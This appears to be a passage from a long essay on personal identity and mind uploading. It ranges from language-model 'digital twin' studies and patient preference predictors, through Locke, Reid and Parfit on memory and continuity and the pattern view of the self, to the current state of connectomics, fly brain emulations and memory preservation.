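*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models can make such guesses. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They then compared its answers with the participant's own on the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality questionnaire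 and several economic games. The participants took the same tests again two weeks later.

In the 2024 version's main result, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own (reported in *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later and her simulation gets 68 right, the score is 68 divided by 80, or 85 per cent.

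A late-2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, shows that much of that score can be reached without knowing anything about the individual. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 per cent of the time, which would score about 75 per cent on the same scale. A simulation given only demographic facts, such as age and race, was right 60.4 per cent of the time, and one given both an interview and survey answers was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Personal information therefore made a real difference, but part of the gain came from looking up answers, since the interviews directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions.

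Personal information didn't improve predictions in the economic games, where participants made choices for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 to 0.29, and predicting the group average for everyone missed by 0.28. The same people's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A description of someone's opinions and life story seems to help a model predict their survey answers much more than their choices with money.

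Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset so that others could test such simulations, which they call digital twins. A sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over several weeks and then answered some of them again. For numerical questions, accuracy was one minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so a guess of 6 on a seven-point question scored about 0.83 if the true answer was 5. On the questions held back for testing, the twins scored 71.7 per cent. People's own repeated answers scored 81.7 per cent and random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, which puts the twins just over halfway between guessing and a person's own consistency.

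Many of the same people then took part in the 19 new studies reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which measured 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748. The model's accuracy was 0.746 when it was given only 14 demographic facts, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 0.734 when it was given no personal information. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, so the twins predicted poorly who would score higher than whom. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

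Accuracy and correlation measure different things, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is also off by one each time, but only its answers reflect the difference between the two people.

Results since then have been better in some settings. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, and their best models reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent and a correlation of 0.59. Their test questions came from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies, which probably explains some of the gap. Park and colleagues' revised simulations, when given both interviews and surveys, agreed with the real person on 73 per cent of questions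 and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the humans. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models estimating people's personalities from their writing often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't by itself show that a model has captured an individual.

All these tests cover a tiny part of *f*. They mostly use isolated questions with a few possible answers, asked within weeks of the interview or survey, so they give little evidence of how someone would respond after ten years of unfamiliar experiences. Better models could close that gap. If one predicted everything a man would say for the rest of his life, it would have to contain very good information about him. But his wife might come close to predicting him after forty years of marriage, and nobody thinks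 that makes her the same person. We would still have to ask whether anything in the model was thinking and, if so, whether it was him.

### Speaking for a patient

Prediction could be useful in medicine even if it doesn't answer those questions. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide about treatment, doctors often ask relatives what he would have wanted. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on material such as the patient's writing and past medical decisions. It would estimate which treatment he would choose, which might help relatives who don't know or can't agree.

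In one question, Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of killing them to prevent a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent of the humans refused, but only 4 per cent of the twins did. Even if every refusing twin belonged to someone who also refused, the twins were wrong about at least two people in five. The question was hypothetical, but a model with the same bias could consent to risky treatment for many patients who would have refused it.

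A more accurate model would give the doctors better evidence of what the patient wants, but its answer would count only as evidence about him. If he wakes up, understands his condition and refuses the treatment selected using the model, the doctors should do what he says, even if nothing in his past suggested he would refuse.

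## Is a human an information pattern?

If a model could give all of a man's answers without being him, something besides the answers must make him who he is. On the pattern view, Lawrence's third answer, this is the organisation of his mind: his memories, beliefs, intentions and character, and how they affect one another. Block's table contains Aunt Bertha's replies, but nothing in it remembers her wedding or intends to phone her sister. If the pattern view is right, Bertha herself might one day exist on a computer.

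The idea that a person can remain the same person when her material changes is much older than computers. Philosophers first defended it as a theory about memory, and others have been correcting that theory ever since.

### Locke and the memory criterion

The classic statement is in Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In a chapter he added in 1694, he argued that as far back as someone's consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts, "so far reaches the identity of that person". For Locke, it doesn't matter what carries the consciousness. Just as an animal's life continues while its particles change, one consciousness could continue through a "succession of several substances" and make them a single person. Changing substance would no more make someone two people than changing clothes would. Locke adds that if someone's little finger were cut off and their consciousness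 went with it, the finger would be the person.

In Locke's best-known case, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, bringing all the prince's thoughts with it. Locke held that the result is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler, because he used "man" to mean the human animal. He thought that a parrot able to reason and philosophise would still be a parrot, and that a man with no more reason than a parrot would still be a man. So Locke could agree with the animalists about what a human is and disagree with them about what makes someone the same person. When Lawrence says that a human is a pattern, he answers a question about humans with the kind of answer Locke gave about persons.

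Locke says little about what consciousness is, and scholars still argue about what he meant. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took him to mean memory. Margaret Atherton objects that this leaves out the consciousness people have when they aren't remembering anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. She takes Locke to be describing a single centre of consciousness that continues through time, much as an organism's life does. But the memory reading has had more influence, and it leads to the memory criterion, under which a past or future person is you if you can now remember an experience she had then, or she can then remember one you are having now.

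Suppose a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. This is impossible because identity is transitive. Reid raised this objection in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), using the example of a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten a beating at school that the officer still remembered.

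The usual repair is to allow indirect links. The old woman remembers things the lawyer did, and the lawyer at that time remembered the student's life, so a chain of overlapping memories joins the old woman to the student. Most adults have such a chain going back many years, because on nearly every day they remembered something from the day before.

### Remembering what happened to somebody else

Memory has another problem as a basis for personal identity. In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), the English theologian Joseph Butler argued that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal Identity", just as knowing something presupposes that it is true. Leibniz had made much the same point earlier, as Ayers notes in *Contemporary Reactions to Locke's Theory*.

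Suppose two sisters both seem to remember being lost in a department store at age four, though it happened to only one of them. The other has heard the story so often that she pictures it as if it had happened to her. Only the sister who was lost really remembers it. But if we count her memory as genuine *because* she is the person who was lost, we can't use that memory to explain what makes her that person.

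Philosophers answered Butler by inventing quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives three conditions for an accurate quasi-memory.

1. Someone has an apparent memory of a certain past experience.
2. That experience occurred.
3. The apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on the experience.

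To show why the cause of a memory matters, Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember the last few moments before a blow knocks them out, so his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him. The sister who was never lost fails the third condition in a similar way, because her apparent memory comes from the family's stories. We can learn this by tracing the memory to its source, without first deciding which sister is which.

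Reid also complained that Locke confused identity with our evidence for it. If you remember breaking a window, your memory is good evidence that you did it, but remembering it now can't have made you the one who broke it. A defender of Locke can reply that the theory doesn't require memory to change the past. The causal links between a boy and an old man could make them one person without creating anything the boy did, just as water flowing from one bridge to the next makes the river under them one river without creating the upper stretch.

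Butler thought that such repairs were hopeless because personal identity, in the strict sense, requires the same substance. In his view, a tree that has replaced all its particles is the same tree only in a loose sense, which is good enough for settling who owns it. The usual candidate for a substance that lasts a person's whole life is a soul. Parfit thinks the idea of a soul makes sense, and he describes what evidence for souls might have looked like. In his example, a Japanese woman claims to remember life as a Celtic warrior and says where she buried a bracelet before the battle that killed her. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, in ground undisturbed for 2,000 years. If most people had memories that could be confirmed in this way, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memories. Nobody has found such evidence, and a great deal of evidence suggests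 that the brain carries them.

### Connectedness and continuity

You can't recall anything from dreamless sleep, so even a memory criterion that allows long chains of quasi-memory implies that the person asleep in your bed last night was somebody else. Sydney Shoemaker avoided this problem by replacing memory with causal dependence among mental states in general. You had most of your current beliefs while you slept, and you have them now partly because you had them then. Desires and character traits persist in a similar way, and intentions cause later actions. On this broader theory, someone might survive complete amnesia. Parfit says he would prefer amnesia to surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

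He uses these causal links to define two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct connections, such as the one between an experience and a memory of it. It comes in degrees, since there may be several thousand connections between someone today and someone yesterday, or only one. Connectedness is strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many connections as hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

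Let *C*(*x*, *y*) be the number of direct connections between someone on day *x* and someone on day *y*, and let *N* be the number that nearly everyone has from each day to the next. Two consecutive days are strongly connected if *C*(*x*, *x* + 1) ≥ *N*/2. If every pair of consecutive days from day 0 to day *n* is strongly connected, the person on day *n* is continuous with the person on day 0.

Suppose *N* is 1,000, and a woman who starts with 1,000 connections loses one in every thousand each day while forming new ones. She is always strongly connected to herself the day before, because 999 connections remain and 500 would be enough. But the number of original connections left after *d* days is about 1,000 × 0.999ᵈ, which falls below 500 on day 693. After twenty years, the expected number is less than one. She would still be continuous with the woman she was at the start, because she was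 strongly connected from each day to the next. Real forgetting is less regular, but most people's connections to their distant past do weaken while their day-to-day connections stay strong.

This is why a theory of identity needs continuity. Continuity is transitive, because two chains can always join end to end, but strong connectedness isn't. Continuity as Parfit (1973) defined it in earlier work also has no degrees. He still considers connectedness more important.

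### Which causes count

Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with the past person. The last condition deals with copying. The criterion has three versions, which differ on what counts as the right kind of cause. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the person's brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all.

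In one of Parfit's stories, a machine scans his body and destroys it, and another machine builds an exact replica somewhere else. The process reliably passes on his memories and intentions, but not in the normal way, so the replica is Parfit on both wide versions and someone else on the narrow one. A person can believe that the replica is Parfit without believing in souls. Someone who thinks that every mental event is a physical event in a brain can still think that he would survive with a new brain.

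Parfit supports the wide versions by comparing them with artificial eyes. Suppose a blind woman gets a device that sends her optic nerve the same signals as a natural eye would, so she again has visual experiences that match what is in front of her. This would be just as good as seeing, even if we insist that real seeing requires the normal cause. The comparison supports Parfit's claim that unusual continuity can be as good as the ordinary kind. It gives less support to the claim that the replica is Parfit, because the woman exists throughout to benefit from her new eyes, while people disagree about whether Parfit still exists to benefit from his new body.

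### From memory to information

Engineers arrived at a similar idea. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared people to whirlpools, which keep their shape as water runs through them. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) recounts his proposal in the 1950s that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. It also describes a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a robot surgeon strips away a patient's brain layer by layer, reads the information in each layer and transfers it to a computer. By the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in the computer with his consciousness exactly as it was.

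Moravec called his view "pattern identity" and contrasted it with the view that people are their bodies. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it runs past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water is always new.

A whirlpool or a stream can outlast its material when new material flows in gradually. Moravec's patient changes all his material in one operation, and the computer receives a description of his brain. Whether he could survive this depends on what we mean by saying that a person *is* a pattern. Some writers mean it as a claim about what a mind is, not about survival. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. This theory doesn't settle how much a mind can change and still be the same one.

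Suppose two friends are playing chess in a café when it closes. They write down the position, set it up on a board at home and carry on. In another city, two strangers happen to reach the same position. The position is a type that both pairs share, and the arrangement of pieces on the café table was one token of it. The strangers are playing a different game from the friends, whose game continued at home because they set up the second board from the first.

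Calling a person a pattern could mean three things. She might be the abstract pattern, like a chess position. She might be one running instance of it, in a particular brain or computer, like the pieces on a particular café table. Or she might persist through a causal chain of instances, like a chess game.

If Moravec's patient is an abstract pattern, the operation can't kill him, but neither could a bullet, because destroying one instance of a pattern doesn't destroy the pattern. If he is the instance that was running in his brain, he died during the operation and someone just like him woke up. If he persists through a causal chain, he survived if the surgeon's copying is the right kind of link. Philosophers who hold psychological theories of personal identity disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker thinks you could move from one organism to another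 by a transfer of brain states, and Peter Unger thinks you couldn't.

### Can a pattern wake up?

An abstract pattern can't do most of the things people do, such as sit in a room, wake up or get hungry. A chess position, for example, has no location, and nobody can knock it over. Eric Olson and the American philosopher Susan Schneider both make this objection, and Schneider uses it against the popular comparison between minds and software. A program, considered as a set of instructions, is as abstract as an equation, so it has no location and causes nothing. A computer running the program does have a location, and it warms the room. So a person can't be a program, though she might be something that runs one.

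Butler similarly wrote that only "a Being", and not an "abstract Notion", is capable of happiness or misery. Reid complained that when Locke talks of the same consciousness in different substances, he can mean only the same kind of consciousness. Two men can have the same kind of headache, but neither can have the other's. Reid concluded that if personal identity consisted in consciousness, we would be the same kind of person from one moment to the next but never the same individual.

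A person's exact pattern also changes over time. Bertha has different memories on Tuesday than she had on Monday, so if she were Monday's pattern, the person living her life on Tuesday would not be Bertha. A looser description could fit her on both days, but it might also fit her twin sister.

The best reply to all this is to drop the claim that a person is a type. A defender of the pattern view can say that a person is a concrete thing, located wherever her current instance is, and that the pattern is the criterion for whether she *continues*. Similarly, a wave at sea keeps changing its water, but it is always in a particular place and can knock a swimmer over. Parfit borrows Hume's comparison of the soul to a republic. A nation's existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory, but that doesn't make the nation an abstract object.

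This reply answers the objection, but it means that fewer things count as the same person under the pattern view. If a stranger's brain came to match Bertha's by chance, the stranger wouldn't be Bertha, because nothing about Bertha caused the match. A stored file of her brain data wouldn't be Bertha either, since the file doesn't think or feel.

It also leaves open whether Moravec's patient exists while he is only stored data. Parfit discusses a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. Some people would say the watch existed throughout, and others that it stopped existing and then came back, but its owner can still say he has the watch he was given as a boy. But the watch's parts were there the whole time. None of the patient's parts end up in the computer, so anyone who thinks he survived must rely entirely on the causal chain.

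### Information and the body

Moravec's story assumes that a brain scan can capture everything that matters about the patient. Hayles, an American literary scholar, argues that this assumption became easier to make after Claude Shannon and Wiener formalised information as something distinct from whatever carries it. People could then imagine information as a bodiless fluid that flows unchanged from one material to another. She thinks Turing's test had already encouraged people to ignore the body, and she describes Moravec's story as the test's successor, designed to show that machines can hold human consciousness. Hayles doubts that consciousness would stay the same in an entirely different medium, because she thinks the body shapes how we think.

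An assumption with a history can still be true, but Hayles is right to be suspicious of the story, because Moravec simply stipulates that the patient wakes up unchanged. Information also moves freely between materials only after people have agreed on what counts as the message. A record company can release a song on vinyl or on disc because everyone agrees that only the sound matters, but nobody has settled what has to be preserved in a person. Caroline thinks her personality changed each time her body did, and if she is right, the surgeon would have to copy her hormones, aches and appetites as well as her brain. A pattern theorist can accept this and simulate the whole body, but the pattern would then be much larger and would include much of what Hayles accused Moravec of leaving out.

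### Would the pattern be conscious?

Even a perfect copy of the patient's functional organisation might not be conscious. Functional organisation is the way a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. John Searle, an American philosopher, argued that simulating something doesn't produce it. For example, a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. If consciousness depends on the chemistry of neurons, a machine could have the patient's organisation and say it was him without feeling anything.

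The philosopher David Chalmers replied to this kind of worry in the 1990s with an argument about gradual replacement. Imagine that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, and each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. Her organisation stays the same, so she behaves as before. If silicon can't support consciousness, she must lose hers at some point. If it vanished all at once, a single chip would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, halfway through she would look at a tomato, see a washed-out pink and sincerely insist that it was bright red. She would be attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that her consciousness would stay the same throughout.

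In another version of the argument, surgeons put a silicon circuit beside part of her brain and add a switch to change between the two. If the silicon gave her different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make the tomato look red, then blue, then red again. She wouldn't notice, because her organisation would stay the same.

Both arguments depend on how badly people can misjudge their own experience. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be very wrong about it. Chalmers can answer that those patients have impaired judgement, whereas the woman with the chips reasons as well as ever. This is a fairly good answer, but his argument also assumes that a chip could have all the effects a neuron has on its neighbours. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument shows only that the machine would have experiences *like* the patient's. Whether they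 would be the patient's own depends on the causal chain.

### How much detail has to match?

Anyone who holds the pattern view must also explain how much detail has to match for two patterns to count as the same. "A cheerful retired nurse who is devoted to her grandchildren" is too coarse, because it describes thousands of people, and the exact position of every molecule in Bertha's brain is too fine, because it no longer describes even Bertha a second later. The right level must be somewhere in between, but the pattern view doesn't specify where. It might be enough to preserve her beliefs and memories, or it might be necessary to preserve the strength of every connection between her neurons, whether or not anyone can measure it.

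The causal-chain version makes this easier because it doesn't demand an exact match. People change a little every day and survive, and Parfit allows for this by counting half the usual number of connections as enough, though he says we can't plausibly define exactly what is enough. But even a rough threshold requires a way of counting. Suppose a man, like nearly everyone else, normally carries 100 memories of past events from one day to the next, and an operation leaves him with 60. If we count events, he has kept more than half. But if the 60 memories he kept contain five details each and the 40 he lost contained ten each, he has kept only 300 of 700 details, or 43 per cent, which is below the threshold.

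Some connections also seem to matter more than others, a difference that a simple count would ignore. Parfit would rather have amnesia than an obnoxious character, which suggests that a few traits can outweigh many memories.

An ordinary night's sleep is one reasonable benchmark. If moving someone into a computer altered her mind no more than a night's sleep does, at every level of detail we could check, it would be odd to object that the transfer had lost too much of her pattern. We could still object that the continuity had the wrong cause.

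Parfit thinks the question "Will that person be me?" sometimes has no right answer. He imagines a club that stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about being revived, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether this is the same club, and we can only choose how to describe it. He thinks the question about a person can be empty in the same way, though he admits this is hard to believe.

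Prime Intellect can avoid the grain problem when it only has to restore Caroline as she was, because it can put every atom back in its place. But for the man who wants to become a tiger, it has to change most of what he is made of and how he is arranged, so somebody has to decide which parts of his pattern the tiger must keep.

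## Could the pattern be read out of a brain and run elsewhere?

Whether anyone could read a brain and run it on a computer, as Moravec's robot surgeon does, is a question for neuroscience. The goal, called whole-brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* when the idea was still mostly theoretical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The three tasks are recording the brain's structure, working out how each part behaves, and running a model of the whole.

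Zanichelli and colleagues use the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, because nothing in it corresponds to the memory. By this definition, the digital twins that answered surveys for people were simulations, however well they scored.

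### Recording the structure

To map an animal's wiring, researchers preserve its brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

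The first connectome, published in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. The map took 15 years to make and included about 5,000 chemical synapses. It combined slices from several worms, and later maps showed that up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. So if each worm has its own pattern, the 1986 map doesn't contain it.

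Much larger maps of single animals now exist. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly. They identified 166,691 neurons, and their software detected 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them. The imaging took 13 months, and correcting the map took an estimated 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections have both ends on neurons that someone has checked. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side, where the thinnest branches are hard to trace.

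In Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the journal version in September 2026, two of the researchers call this the largest brain map to date. That is fair if only complete maps are counted. A partial map of mouse visual cortex covers a cubic millimetre, about twelve times the volume of the fly sample, and contains 523 million detected synapses. But it has fewer neurons, about 120,000, and people have checked only a small fraction of them. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Researchers identified some 16,000 cells in it and had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

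The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes. These obstacles are enormous, but they are matters of cost and effort. Preserved tissue lasts, so researchers can take as long as they need to photograph it.

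### Working out how each part behaves

A connectome maps the connections between neurons, but it leaves out the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it and the electrical properties of each neuron, among other things (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Electron microscopes also reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses.

The direct way to learn these things is to record the activity of a living brain. The largest recordings use dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and the glow is often too slow to show each time a neuron fires.

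Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Scientists would therefore have to infer most of a human brain's behaviour from its structure, and they don't yet know how. Predictions based on wiring alone can be wrong. In one experiment, researchers switched on worm neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

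### Running the model

Computing power is a smaller problem than the lack of data. A simplified model of a mouse brain needs about as many calculations per second as one modern chip can do, but several times the memory the chip has. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simple neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from any particular person.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the best test of how well a brain can be modelled from its wiring alone. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, taken from an earlier map of a female fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge they give it, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons follow the same rule, and the researchers adjusted only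 one number, which sets how strongly each synapse acts.

When researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring and in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled. The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and did the same in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would not lift the proboscis also did so.

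That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the 95 per cent accuracy for motor behaviour reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But only 14 of the types lift the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87 per cent. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14, with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. This is impressive for such a simple model, but it covers only one movement. Some of the errors have identifiable causes. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so switching on a neuron that only quiets others has no effect. The model also leaves out the slower chemical signals that one of the wrongly predicted types seems to need.

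Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's nervous system for forty years, but their models of the worm are still partial. The most complete, BAAIWorm, reproduces 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm can wriggle in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Other researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds.

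### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, showed a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Its co-founder called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. The team used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each affected the body's movements.

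Controllers trained to imitate walking flies move the legs, so the brain model influences when the fly walks and which way it turns, but not how it moves its legs. The team describes the fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the company warns that its results don't prove that structure is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

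Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain. The mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and the projects under way in 2025 aimed to map 2 or 3 per cent.

More demonstrations followed the release of the male fly map, including a virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for instance, had been trained so heavily on one track that it made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other tracks.

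Even Shiu and colleagues' careful tests involved feeding and grooming, which nearly every fly can do without being taught. Fly brains are also very alike. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of their fly's neurons to cell types in other flies' maps. So the models have recovered something about flies in general. To capture Aunt Bertha, an emulation would need what distinguishes her from her sister, and much of that is learned.

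### Memory after the brain falls silent

A scan of a preserved brain could contain Bertha's memories only if they are stored in something that lasts when the brain's electrical activity stops. Surgery provides good evidence that long-term memories are stored this way. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until they can safely stop the blood flow for a while, and the brain's electrical activity stops too. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of brain preservation methods, reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some people whose hearts stopped from cold after an avalanche have also kept their memories.

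If memories existed only as electrical activity, these patients would have woken up without their memories. Short-term memory probably does depend on activity, so someone emulated from a preserved brain might lose the memory of the last few moments before the procedure, as Parfit's climber did when he was knocked out.

The surgery doesn't show *which* stable features store memories, because the patient keeps the same brain throughout, down to its molecules. In mature hippocampal tissue, cold makes dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit, disappear. They come back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something else must record where they belong, and a scanner might also need to capture that.

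In a more extreme case, worms kept learned behaviours after researchers preserved them at very low temperatures and revived them, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*. One of that paper's authors ran the experiment, and no independent team has repeated it.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists on this question. Thirty-three had published on how brains store memories, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details".

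The survey then described a brain chemically fixed and stored at very low temperature under ideal conditions. Respondents estimated the probability that it would keep enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 per cent, but few answers were close to that. They clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent.

Respondents also estimated the chance that someone could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the builder had only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave, and 62 per cent with electrical recordings from the same animal's neurons. Many respondents evidently think that structure leaves out something about the individual. Electrical recordings are also the data researchers are least able to collect from a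 large brain. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

These figures need some caution because only 12.1 per cent of the memory researchers and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded, although the invitation didn't mention brain preservation. One of the survey's authors also works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject. The memory researchers were less optimistic about decoding, with a median of 30 per cent against 50 per cent for the others, but a gap that size could be due to chance in such a small group.

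### States that nobody can copy

All these estimates assume that scanning a brain only requires recording enough detail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questions this assumption in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. Part of his case rests on the no-cloning theorem, under which no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

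A quantum system can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two, which we can write as 0 + 1. A machine that copies 0 and 1 turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine's output for a combination is the combination of its outputs for each part, so it turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two separate copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11. That is a different state, so the machine has not copied 0 + 1. Ordinary files can be copied because they use only plain 0s and 1s.

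Aaronson considers whether some microscopic states, which he calls freebits, go back to the initial conditions of the universe and are so unpredictable that nobody could give reliable odds on them. If brains amplify such states into decisions, no scanner could copy everything that shapes what a person will do. Turing had a similar idea at 19. He wrote to the mother of a friend who had died that the will might act on atoms in a small part of the brain, with the rest of the body amplifying the effect. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of his own version. He thinks it could be refuted, for example if outsiders could predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator.

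Few neuroscientists expect memory to depend on quantum effects. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else a memory scan might need besides a static snapshot, only 5.2 per cent chose quantum-level properties. Most respondents also thought a scan could ignore the atomic-level details of molecules. Fragile quantum states are an unlikely basis for memory because constant collisions in warm tissue disturb them very quickly, while memories last for decades and survive deep cooling.

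This is a strong argument about memory, but Aaronson's proposal is mainly about choices. Even if he is right, a copy could have all of Bertha's memories and still sometimes order tea when she would have ordered coffee. Her own microscopic states change a great deal overnight, so an emulation can leave them out if it only needs to preserve what survives a night's sleep, although whether it would *be* Bertha is a separate question.

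### What a preserved brain would have to reveal

Researchers can now capture most of the wiring of one fly and use it to predict some of the reactions that flies share. They can't yet do this for a mouse. None of the models described here reproduces a memory that a particular animal acquired, so the central claim behind human emulation is still untested.

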